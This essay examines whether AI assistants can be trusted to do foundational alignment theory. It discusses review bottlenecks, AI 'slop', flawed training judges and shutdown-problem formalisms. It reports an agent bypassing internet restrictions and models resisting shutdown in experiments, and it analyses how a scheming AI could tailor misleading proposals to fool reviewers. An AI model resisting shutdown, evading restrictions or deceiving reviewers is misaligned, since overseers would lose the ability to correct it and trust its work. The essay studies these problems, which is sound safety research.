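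Redwood Research also expresses the tax as lead time, the head start the AIs need over outside dangers such as a reckless competitor. It uses three months as an example, but its estimate that AIs starting well would have good odds assumes a lead of only about one month.

The AIs wouldn't necessarily need the whole lead at the start, because they could extend it by persuading governments to act, coordinating with foreign rivals or sabotaging them. But this would mean letting AIs exercise considerable political power before anyone had finished the theory that might show whether to trust them with it.

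### The bottleneck of human review

Even a small amount of human judgement can use up most of the available time. Suppose the remaining research would take people *W* years, AI does its share *s* times faster, and a fraction *h* of the work still requires human judgement at human speed. The total time is

*T = W(h + (1 − h)/s)*

With 50 years of work, the results are:

| Share needing human judgement | AI 100 times faster | AI unlimited in speed |
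|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 years | 0 |
| 1% | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| 5% | 3 years | 2.5 years |
| 20% | 10.4 years | 10 years |

If humans do 5% of the work, replacing AI that is 100 times faster than humans with AI of unlimited speed saves only six months. To finish in three months with AI that is 500 times faster, humans could do no more than about 0.3% of the work.

This is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Anthropic says it has run into the same problem with software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that human code review became the constraint once Claude was producing more code.

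One response is for people to review less of what AIs do. At Anthropic, according to Raj, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' activity each week and passes about 50 of the most serious to humans. This may be reasonable for catching misbehaviour, but it would be riskier for foundational theory, where a mistaken early definition can affect everything built on it.

The formula assumes that humans and AIs take turns, which is pessimistic. AIs could continue with one problem while people reviewed another, and an organisation could hire more reviewers if it could find enough qualified ones. AI assistance might also make each reviewer faster.

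In other ways the formula is too optimistic. It treats *h* as fixed, but AIs that produce a hundred candidate theories may create far more reading than humans would have faced in their own research. It leaves out the work that has to be redone when reviewers reject an answer, and it counts the job as finished when they wrongly accept one. It also requires knowing *W*, and for a theory whose central concepts are still missing, 50 years could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

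### Which research AI automates first

A takeoff that is gradual for AI research can still be sudden for theory. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that AI companies have a strong reason to automate their own research first, because success there speeds up all their later work. They can put off developing other abilities, except those they need to raise or earn money, until this strategy yields less. The post therefore predicts that AI research will be automated fairly steadily and other intellectual work more abruptly. It also predicts a year or two in which public models are much worse at unrelated tasks than they could be, because talented people are working on other things.

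Developers are likely to neglect foundational theory in this way, because it has little commercial value and they can't easily train a model on definitions when nobody has an agreed way to score them. By the time they turned to it, their systems might already be very capable at AI research and close to the point where people couldn't correct them. The period for leaving the theory to AI assistants would then begin late, even if the whole takeoff took years.

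Training methods have the same effect, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, works best where software can check success, as in coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues expect a self-sustaining acceleration to appear first in abilities like these. They suggest that AI could solve long-standing mathematical puzzles while progress in less self-contained fields stays slow, although a narrow system might also discover a better way to learn that helps in every field.

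On this account, AI would automate different parts of foundational theory at different times, with proofs coming early. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, in late November 2026, that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis in the formal language Lean. AI would probably take longer to automate choosing what to prove about agency and deciding whether a definition captures it.

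The order in which AIs gain these abilities isn't fixed. If conceptual ability lags partly because few people have tried to train it, a modest effort on datasets and tests might bring large gains. This effort would help most if it improved AIs' theoretical work more than their ability to do AI research or deceive people. But some of the improvement would probably carry over to scheming.

### Whether people can buy more time

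The events of 2026 show that companies can stop, at least briefly. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. After an agent bypassed internet restrictions in September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool-using work for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November.

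A pause of a few weeks could be valuable at the right moment. If trustworthy AIs did theory 100 times faster than people and never had to wait for people, a four-week pause would allow nearly eight years' worth of research. Human theorists using today's assistants would get only a little more than four weeks' worth done. But the September pause covered tool-using work as well as training, so it would have stopped many of the AIs needed for a plan that defers the theory to them.

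The policy think tank IFP proposes a form of "pacing" that fits the plan better. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move computing power and talent to other work, including research that makes further automation safer. AIs could then continue alignment research while capabilities research slowed.

Getting rivals to do this together is harder. The Next Web reports that Anthropic argues a pause by one company would only change who leads, and that it wants a way for companies in several countries to slow down and verify that the others have too. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled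 in speed by October, the month after Amodei's appeal.

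## Why answers to foundational questions may be hard to check

Extra time helps only if people can tell whether the assistants' answers are right. A scheming AI might mislead them on purpose, but people could also end up with the wrong theory without any deliberate deception. Developers would train an AI to produce research that reviewers approve of. The reviewers would approve of some of it for bad reasons, and the AI would learn to produce more research like it.

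### Slop instead of scheming

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, considers this a more likely route to disaster than scheming. In his scenario, a company builds an AI of roughly human ability, and its alignment team asks the AI how to make a superintelligence safe. The AI returns slop, which is output that looks good to its reviewers but is wrong or empty. The team can't test the proposal on a superintelligence without risking everyone's life, and the team's experience is with much weaker systems, so it misses the flaw. The company adopts the proposal and lets its AI improve itself, and by the time anyone discovers the mistake, nobody can undo it.

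Wentworth thinks 2% to 20% is a sensible range for the chance that an early AI schemes successfully, but he expects most of the danger to come from other problems. He also doesn't think it helps much to pass the work down through several generations of AI, since slop at any point could make the whole process fail.

Developers could test the AI on problems with checkable answers, but Wentworth expects the same AI to make real breakthroughs in physics and produce slop about alignment. Training rewards good work when people can check the answers, but when they can't, work that plays to evaluators' predictable biases can score higher than work that is right. He sees this pattern already, since AI does its most impressive work in mathematics and programming contests, where checking is easiest. If the AI solved old puzzles in physics and made surprising predictions that came true, that would still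 be useful evidence that it was capable of good research, but it wouldn't show that the AI was doing good research on a question where its training had rewarded something else.

One commenter objected that an AI able to do good alignment research would know when it was writing slop. The commenter argued that to find arguments that fool a particular group of researchers, the AI would have to think about their psychology as well as about alignment. Wentworth disagrees, arguing that a language model might write excellent research after one prompt and mediocre research after another, because the second prompt leads it to predict what a mediocre researcher would write. It can do this without considering what a better researcher would have written. Even an AI that could recognise the flaws would need some reason to avoid them, and training for approval doesn't provide one. If he is right, an AI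 may be able to spot slop but not use that ability. Developers could try to get the AI to use it by training it to criticise its own work, but then they would have to judge the criticism.

Another objection is that slop should also hold back AI capabilities. If an AI's safety ideas sound good but don't work, its ideas for improving itself should have the same defect, and the company would never reach superintelligence with its help. On this view, "slop" is only another name for what a weak AI produces, and the main problem is that people will learn how to build a superintelligence before they learn how to align one, with or without AI's help. A company can also use bad human arguments to convince itself that it has solved alignment.

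Errors in foundational theory may be hard to catch because they might not appear until someone builds the system that the theory was for. The usual answer to concerns about checking is that developers can run a proposed improvement, quickly see whether the system gets better, and discard the change if it doesn't. But this test misses mistakes that only become apparent later. One researcher describes watching a developer try a tool that was supposed to build whole applications from a prompt. The developer thought it was like magic after a few simple examples, then lost almost all enthusiasm over the next few hours. With a more capable tool that had the same weakness, the disappointment might take months.

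This exchange also suggests that an AI that answered "I don't know" would be much less dangerous than one that gave a persuasive wrong answer, provided the company took the admission seriously. Intermediate systems might produce convincing evidence that building a superintelligence is too risky, which could make people more cautious.

### Training against a flawed judge

In response to Clymer's plan for passing the work to AI, Yudkowsky asked him how humans could train an AI that they are justified in trusting to give good alignment arguments if they can't tell good ones from bad ones. When people can recognise a solution, machine learning can often train a model to produce one. But if the judge makes mistakes, training will also teach the model to produce bad arguments that the judge approves.

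Yudkowsky's example is Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. Suppose that in 2020 the foundation wanted an AI that would tell it honestly whether its forecast of human-level AI around 2050 was groundless, but could train the AI only on material the foundation itself had produced. Suppose also that whenever it held an essay contest to find out what it was getting wrong, its judges gave the prize to someone who said the risk was even smaller than the foundation thought. It is hard to see how training on such verdicts could produce an AI with better judgement than the judges. Other commenters thought the example was unfair, since 2050 was the middle of a wide range and the forecast gave some weight to much earlier dates. The example doesn't depend on who was right about the forecast, and Yudkowsky says MIRI would have the same problem if it trained an AI on its own verdicts.

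Clymer agrees that rewarding an AI for telling people what they want to hear won't work. He would instead have it imitate how good researchers work. The first AI might do what a particular researcher would do in three months. Several copies of it could build and check an AI that does six months of the researcher's work, and so on until the systems could do decades of work. Each system would only have to judge one slightly more capable than itself.

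Critics pointed out that some work is hard to divide. When each step depends on the one before, ten people with three months each may not be able to replace one person with six. Combining individually safe parts also doesn't guarantee a safe whole. Clymer replied that he had described the scheme mainly to make the disagreement concrete. He actually expects developers to train AI on many tasks with checkable answers and then adjust it for tasks without them. He would then examine whether the AI changes its views in response to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people do.

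That would make the judge's job easier. People who can't tell whether a definition of agency is right may still be able to tell whether someone is weighing evidence sensibly, and they can practise on cases where they know the answer. But training could still exploit the judge's mistakes. Reasonable people often admit uncertainty and concede good points, and an AI could learn to do both without acquiring their judgement.

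Developers can also limit the damage by keeping some judges out of training and using them only to decide whether a finished model is acceptable. If it isn't, they would train another by a different method. The commenter who suggested this had tests for scheming in mind, but it would apply to slop too. Training makes many small adjustments towards whatever the judge rates highly, so the judge's errors have much more influence there than in a choice among a few finished models. Another commenter warned that repeated choices would still favour flaws the judge can't detect, only more slowly.

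### When most proposals are wrong

A reviewer's mistakes do more harm when right answers are rarer. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is right, and that a reviewer accepts 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, the reviewer would accept 90 of the 100 right ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so only about 1.8% of the accepted proposals would be right.

More reviewers would help a lot if they made unrelated mistakes. The table shows what happens if every reviewer has the same success rates and a proposal needs everyone's approval.

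| Reviewers with unrelated mistakes | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| 3 | 73 | 12 | 85% |

If all three reviewers made the same mistakes, the share would stay at 1.8%.

In the discussion under his proposal, Leike argued that avoiding bad proposals matters much more than accepting every good one, because a laboratory can replace lost proposals by generating more. The example supports his argument, since a reviewer who recognised only half of the right proposals but accepted just one in every 2,000 wrong ones would end up with a set that was about half right.

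All these figures assume that nobody has tailored the proposals to the reviewer. Suppose an AI learns to predict the reviewer's verdicts and submits only proposals that will pass. The reviewer then accepts every wrong proposal it receives, so its error rate on wrong proposals rises from 5% to 100%. Because the AI has already done the reviewer's filtering, 1.8% of its submissions are right, but the reviewer's approval provides no further information.

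Stricter selection can make matters worse. Suppose the reviewer gives scores, and 50 of the wrong proposals fit the reviewer's biases so well that they outscore all the right ones. A company that keeps only the 50 highest-scoring proposals will keep no right ones. This is a risk for Leike's idea of sampling a very large number of proposals and keeping the best, because a larger sample is more likely to include some that exploit a weakness in the reviewer that nobody knew about. A new reviewer with different weaknesses, whom the AI had not learned to predict, would again help.

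One commenter in that discussion made a similar argument by counting documents. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of these are right. Then almost all the documents that look promising are wrong, and choosing the ones that look most promising won't find the right ones, so something else has to favour the truth. The commenter thought an AI could manage this if it worked the way the most truthful human researchers do, because the persuasive ideas they reach are mostly true.

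A critic replied that the same counting argument would also discredit human research. Nearly all the persuasive proposals a person could write are wrong too, but people don't choose what to write at random. The critic thought it more informative to imagine delegating the work to a human sociopath. Fooling the evaluator is obviously easier than doing the work if the evaluation is short, but the critic expected that doing the work properly would soon become easier as the evaluation got longer, with equally well-informed reviewers looking for flaws.

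The first commenter accepted that longer review would help, but guessed that 2³⁰⁰ documents might persuade someone during a quick check in training and 2¹⁵⁰ would still persuade a leading researcher after five years of thought. That would leave about a quadrillion persuasive documents for every right one. All the exponents are invented, so the calculation can't settle the matter, but it does show that the two sides disagree about how quickly careful review eliminates persuasive errors. Even in a gradual takeoff, a leading researcher may not have five years to spend on one proposal.

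Human authors also have the advantage of knowing something about how they reached an idea, which they can explain to people who know what to look for. Inventing a whole train of thought is harder for a person than inventing a conclusion, but it may not be much harder for an AI, especially if its actual thinking is so unlike ours that reaching a conclusion through an argument humans can follow takes more effort than making up the argument afterwards.

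One commenter thought there was basically no question that recognising a good encryption system is easier than inventing one. Another pointed to AES, a widely used encryption standard. Before anyone could recognise a good system, researchers had to discover the kinds of attack it would have to withstand, and this commenter guessed that designing AES took only about a tenth as much effort as discovering those attacks. Even so, nobody has proved that AES is secure. If foundational theory is similar, most of the work may lie in learning how a theory of agency can fail, and people have spent much less time attacking definitions of corrigibility than attacking ciphers. If people left that work to AI assistants, the assistants would be developing the criteria for judging theories as well as the theories themselves.

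### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to find

Human researchers also make mistakes that their colleagues miss, so the case against delegation needs some reason to expect AI to be worse. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute give several in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They worry about research that looks compelling but contains serious errors that nobody has noticed. They deliberately leave aside scheming and cases where researchers know they have failed to align the next system.

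Bowkis and colleagues separate "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear standard of success. People may still be good at judging a fuzzy task. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't state the rule they are using. The difficult cases are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues mostly discuss how to decide what experiments on AI systems imply about safety, but judging the definitions in foundational theory seems to belong in the same category.

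Scientists have often made poor judgements that later work corrected. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 eventually led them to abandon the idea. According to Bowkis and colleagues, alignment can't depend on this kind of correction, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how directly a test measures what people care about and how safe the test is. Capabilities researchers can often try something, observe the result and adjust. But the most direct test of a theory of corrigibility would be to build a superintelligence and try to switch it off, which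 would be dangerous if the theory were wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find than errors in human research:

- Developers optimise AI research for human approval more heavily than people optimise their own, so the errors that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers don't catch.
- AIs may make mistakes that no human would make. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is taking a test for scheming.
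- Research by AIs that share training data, training methods and internal weights may contain the same errors throughout.
- AIs can produce much more research, which makes it harder to see how the results depend on one another and puts pressure on reviewers to hurry.
- Aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that humans are unable to follow.

The argument about approval seems the strongest because it follows from how developers train these systems and applies whenever the judge is imperfect. The argument about alien mistakes is weaker. A strange error may be easier to notice than a familiar one, and once someone discovers that file names can reveal that a task is a test, they can check for this every time. Bowkis and colleagues cite current models that oversell incomplete work, but they acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. They are mainly predicting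 what will happen with harder tasks and more capable systems.

They expect the danger to increase as AIs take over more of the judgement. At first, people would choose the research directions and the measures of success, and AIs would do fairly open-ended work within those limits. Later, the AIs would propose new measures and approaches, while people acted more like a funding body reading the results of research it had paid for. A flaw in a measure an AI had invented would then affect all the research that used it. Similarly, if an AI's definition of corrigibility left out some way of manipulating people, every later proof that a system was corrigible would leave it out too.

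If people can't judge the work directly, they might train AIs on something easier and hope that the skill carries over. For example, Bowkis and colleagues describe training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests when the real goal is for it to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The tasks look similar, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, getting better at predicting their results may not help the AI design a good experiment. People also can't measure how well the skill has carried over without some way to judge the original task. Clymer's plan and the idea of testing AI on physics both face this problem. Bowkis and colleagues think a detailed understanding of how models generalise could solve it. In that case, people would need a theory of how models learn before they could trust AI to work on the theory of agency.

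People could also divide a hard judgement into smaller ones with AI help, for instance through debates between AIs. Bowkis and colleagues consider this useful if each smaller judgement is easier than the original. But experts will still disagree about some of the smaller judgements, and somebody has to combine them.

### Ten papers with one assumption

A conclusion can be wrong even if every result it combines is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an AI has written ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming very unlikely. If they share an assumption that nobody has noticed, the danger could be much greater than it appears.

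For example, suppose people start with even odds that the successor is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers reduce the odds to 1:1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same assumption so completely that the last nine add nothing to the first, the odds fall only to 1:2, a probability of 33%.

Real cases would usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose that after reading all ten papers, people still see a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the probability of scheming returns to 50%. The overall probability of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times the figure for independent papers. Another hundred papers based on the same assumption would hardly lower it, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the assumption is false. Testing the assumption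 would be a better use of the effort.

People may not know what the shared assumption is. Two papers that use the same technique are obviously connected, but Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new system became able to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once. Reviewers could ask an AI to pick the few papers that matter most, which would leave fewer connections to understand, but they would have to trust its choice.

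Foundational theory is particularly exposed to this. Ten theorems about the same definition of an agent may all have flawless proofs, but they are evidence of how real AI systems will behave only if the definition fits those systems. Somebody who finds a flaw in the definition has at least found it for all ten theorems, but somebody has to think of checking the definition first.

### A theory without an outside test

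Physicists gave up the aether because of experiments, but foundational theorists can't count on similar help. Altair, in *Agent foundations*, describes the field as "not really math, not really science". Its theorists want to understand powerful agents as things in the real world, so valid mathematics isn't enough, because it may not describe anything real. Scientists explain things people observe and test their theories by their predictions, but there are no powerful agents to observe, and building one to see what it does could be fatal. Altair doesn't think existing AI models display the phenomenon the field studies, and so spends the time reading mathematics, thinking, trying to prove theorems and talking to other researchers.

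In Altair's view, the field has enough data but too little understanding of it. People know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms start out, but not what such systems will go on to do. Altair compares this with the theory of computation, where Alan Turing almost certainly didn't run experiments to resolve the difficulties in his 1936 paper. Archimedes couldn't have done the same work, because nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. But Altair thinks people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have worked out the theory if they had known they needed it.

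A commenter on *Agent foundations* objects that computation may be an exception. People remember it because it turned out to have a neat mathematical theory, and they forget the many intuitive ideas that didn't. Most pure mathematics never becomes useful either, however elegant. Without experiments, according to the commenter, a theorist could go on proving theorems about the wrong thing indefinitely without finding out. Humans and current AI models are both somewhat like agents, so a theory of agency ought to have consequences for them that someone could check. Another reader defends the method by pointing out that many important scientific ideas, including much of Einstein's work, began with philosophical or mathematical thought. The commenter answers that scientists accepted those ideas only after comparing them with observations.

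Altair largely agrees that the theory must eventually make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and plans to look for concrete applications once there is a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years, there was still no such theory, and Altair wouldn't have been surprised if it took a few more years. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a field can safely wait that long for its first test.

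If AI assistants produced a theory that made surprising and correct predictions about existing models, people would have some evidence for it even if they couldn't follow the reasoning behind it. In a modest example, one commenter's theoretical work led them to predict that language models would, without special training, be reasonably good at approximating an idealised method of prediction that favours simple explanations, and apparently they are. Such evidence is useful, but it comes from systems that people can still correct. A theory might fit all of those systems and still fail for the more powerful one it was meant to make safe.

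The theory of computation also had support that didn't depend on experiments. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Turing proposed definitions of computation that looked very different, and Turing proved that they were equivalent. When people start from different ideas and arrive at the same concept, that is some evidence that they have found the right one. AI assistants could look for this kind of agreement by producing dozens of definitions of agency and proving which are equivalent. But if all the definitions came from copies of one model, they might agree for the same reason as the ten papers. People would need definitions from sources that didn't share the model's assumptions, and they would have to judge for themselves how different those sources were.

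## What humans may have to settle beforehand

To judge an AI's theory of agency, people need an acceptance criterion, a test that the right answer would pass. When the answer is a definition, somebody has to work out what that test is, and until they do, an AI could give the right answer without anyone recognising it. Researchers have run into this problem on several foundational questions, and their attempts show how much people may have to supply before they can delegate the rest.

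### Reasoning about unproved mathematics

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should presumably give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any other truth, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as confident of a conclusion as of the statement that implies it. An ideal reasoner therefore has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which is possible only for someone who already knows all of mathematics.

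According to *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a major obstacle to working out how to assign probabilities to unproven logical claims was that it was "not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Researchers had listed properties that a good reasoner should have, and the paper collects 17 of them. For example, a good reasoner should be well calibrated, so that about 30% of the claims it considers 30% likely turn out to be true. It shouldn't be certain of anything it can't prove. As it sees more examples of a general rule, its confidence in the rule should approach certainty.

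The list couldn't serve as a criterion for an AI to satisfy, because parts of it conflict. No computable method can have beliefs that become fully consistent in the long run and also approach certainty about every true general rule in this way.

Garrabrant and colleagues replaced it with a test based on a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner must buy and sell each share at a price equal to the probability it assigns to the sentence. A trader exploits the reasoner by making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit it.

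Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked about $50 by then and gains 50 cents every day from then on, without end, so the reasoner fails the test. A trader can also exploit inconsistent prices on sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose we can prove that at least one of two sentences is true, but not which one, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. The trader can buy ten shares of each for $5, and together they must be worth at least $10.

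Similar tests had existed for decades, but they required that nobody could exploit the reasoner. A bookmaker who knew one mathematical fact that the reasoner didn't could win a bet against it, so only an all-knowing reasoner would pass. Garrabrant and colleagues considered only efficient traders, which gave them a test that a limited reasoner could pass, and they found an algorithm that passes it. Roughly, the algorithm searches each day for prices at which none of the traders it has considered so far would trade.

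"Logical Induction" lists 17 conditions for good reasoning under logical uncertainty and presents an algorithm designed to meet only two of them, that it be computable and that efficient traders can't exploit it. The paper then proves that ten others follow. This is the best evidence that resistance to exploitation is the right criterion, although it doesn't give people everything they wanted. The algorithm is far too slow to use, many of its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it doesn't determine which questions are worth thinking about.

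Once the criterion existed, people could have delegated much of the remaining work, because finding an algorithm and proving that it meets the criterion are well-defined tasks. But an AI might have found the criterion too. If an assistant had proposed the market test along with proofs of the ten other properties, readers who knew the list could have seen how much of it followed from the test. In that case, people would have needed to supply only the list beforehand, incomplete and inconsistent as it was.

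### What a correctable agent should do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wrote down their conditions first and then tried to meet them. They used an agent with a shutdown button as a simple model of correction. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It always tries to maximise a utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes. The programmers have one score for the agent's normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another for shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

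1. shuts down if someone presses the button;
2. has no incentive to prevent this;
3. has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it;
4. builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise does its normal work.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. If it is too small, the agent will try to keep people away from the button. If it is too large, the agent will want to be shut down and may do something harmful to make the programmers press it. Soares and colleagues therefore examined "utility indifference", which adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same score either way. If someone presses the button, the agent receives

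*value of the actual shutdown + expected value of normal work without a press − expected value of shutting down*

On average, the first and last terms cancel, leaving the agent with what it would have expected from carrying on. It shuts down when told to, and it won't accept any loss in its normal work to change the chance of the shutdown button being pressed.

This meets some of the conditions but violates the fourth. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machinery. It won't accept even a tiny delay to make the machines respond to the shutdown button, because the formula compensates it for any loss from a bad shutdown.

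The second and third conditions fail for a less obvious reason. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The formula scores each action by what happens when the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, the button is left unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The agent therefore expects 10 points and builds the arm. For the same reason, if it expected people to shut it down after good news, it would have an incentive to change those people.

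Soares and colleagues used the list to reject an attractive proposal without building anything, but using it also led them to doubt the list itself. The fourth and fifth conditions conflict, since protecting the shutdown mechanism takes time and effort that the agent could spend on its normal work. An agent that put protecting the mechanism above everything else might waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. It is also unclear what "shut down" means for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping all the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling everything safely might keep parts of the agent running for days.

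Later researchers still use the list without meeting all of it. *Human Control* (2023) reports that no existing algorithm satisfies all the criteria of Soares and colleagues, although one approach does so in some toy problems. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims to satisfy the first three conditions and the last, and offers an extension for the fourth.

Researchers have set different conditions for solving the shutdown problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. He also requires obedience only in specified circumstances. Goldstein and Robinson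 (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, and argue that such AIs needn't manipulate people into shutting them down. An AI assistant asked to "solve the shutdown problem" could therefore produce a solution that only some of these researchers would accept.

Theorems can make the choice clearer. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural responses reject this assumption while others keep it. Software could verify the proof, but people would still have to decide which assumption to give up. They would also have to decide how much loss of performance to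 accept, since Thorstad argues that existing technical solutions impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse.

Even experiments need an agreed criterion for corrigibility. Thorstad describes a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems, then warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, did this 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also explained how to comply. Whether the original result shows a failure of corrigibility depends partly on whether a corrigible agent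 must obey a request it may have misunderstood, which none of the lists of conditions specifies.

### Decision theory and Newcomb's problem

The agent that builds the mechanical arm behaves as though pressing the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. Soares and colleagues compare this behavior to evidential decision theory, and suggest that the agent might do better if it considered what its actions would cause. Experts disagree about which approach is right. The best-known illustration of their disagreement is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

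A very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes. Should you take only the opaque box, or both?

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box can expect an average of $990,000, while people who take both can expect $11,000. Evidential decision theorists therefore recommend taking one box, because that choice is strong evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theorists reply that your choice can't change what is already in the box, so you will have $1,000 more if you take both, whether or not the million is there.

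Philosophers haven't settled the matter. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2020, about 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. People who take one box point out that they usually end up rich, and those who take both answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational behaviour.

Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about how to calculate an action's expected value. Evidential theorists use the probability of each outcome given that you take the action, and causal theorists use the probability that the action would bring the outcome about. An AI could prove that an algorithm always chooses the action with the highest expected value, but this wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides can already prove it for their own algorithms. Agreed axioms would help, but people often judge an axiom by whether it gives the answer they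 already accept in the disputed cases. If developers trained an AI on philosophers' verdicts, its answer might depend mainly on which philosophers they had hired.

Newcomb's problem becomes easier if one asks what kind of agent to build. Someone who accepts causal decision theory has good reason to build an agent that takes one box if the predictor has yet to examine it, because the design will cause the predictor to put in the million. The two sides can therefore agree about the design while disagreeing about the choice. They may disagree about the design too if the predictor made its prediction before anyone designed the agent, but much of the dispute is gone. People who leave decision theory to AI might not have to solve Newcomb's problem first, but they would have to say whether they wanted a theory of rational choices or of good designs.

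Garrabrant and colleagues' work also leaves part of the difficulty unresolved. A program that always produces the same output may need to consider what would happen if it produced a different one, even though that is logically impossible. Mathematicians often give sensible answers to similar questions, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear how well their approach handles such questions.

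### Looking for counterexamples

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, took another approach to judging proposals. The problem is how to train an AI to tell people what it knows. In the paper's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might steal the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the cameras. The AI might know this, but the people watching the screen would think everything was fine.

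People could reward a system for answering questions correctly, but only when they knew the answers. In those cases, a system that reports what the AI knows about the diamond would do as well as one that works out what a person watching the screen would believe and says that. The second system would be wrong whenever the screen misled that person, which is when people would most need a correct answer.

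The researchers judged proposals through a game. A "builder" suggests a training method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it could produce the second kind of system. For example, the builder might suggest giving the human judges better tools so that they can label harder cases. The breaker replies that the AI could learn to predict what people with those tools would believe, and that some thefts would still fool those people. One convincing counterexample is enough to reject a proposal, even if the situation is unlikely. In early 2022 the centre ran a contest, received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, but the problem remained unsolved.

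Searching for counterexamples to a proposal suits AI assistance better than asking whether the proposal seems good. An AI could make proposals or look for counterexamples, and people could often check a counterexample in a few minutes, even if it had taken a long time to find. They wouldn't need to trust the AI that found it. But a proposal that has survived every attack so far may still be wrong, and a dishonest AI could withhold a counterexample that would defeat it.

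### What has to come first

These cases suggest that people need to decide early what they want a theory to do and which mistakes they won't accept, because otherwise they can't tell an assistant what to look for. They can usually leave the algorithms, proofs and counterexamples for the assistant to work out later.

| Question | What people need to decide | What assistants could then find |
|---|---|---|
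| Unproved mathematics | Which properties of good reasoning to sacrifice when some conflict | Algorithms that pass a test, and proofs of what else follows |
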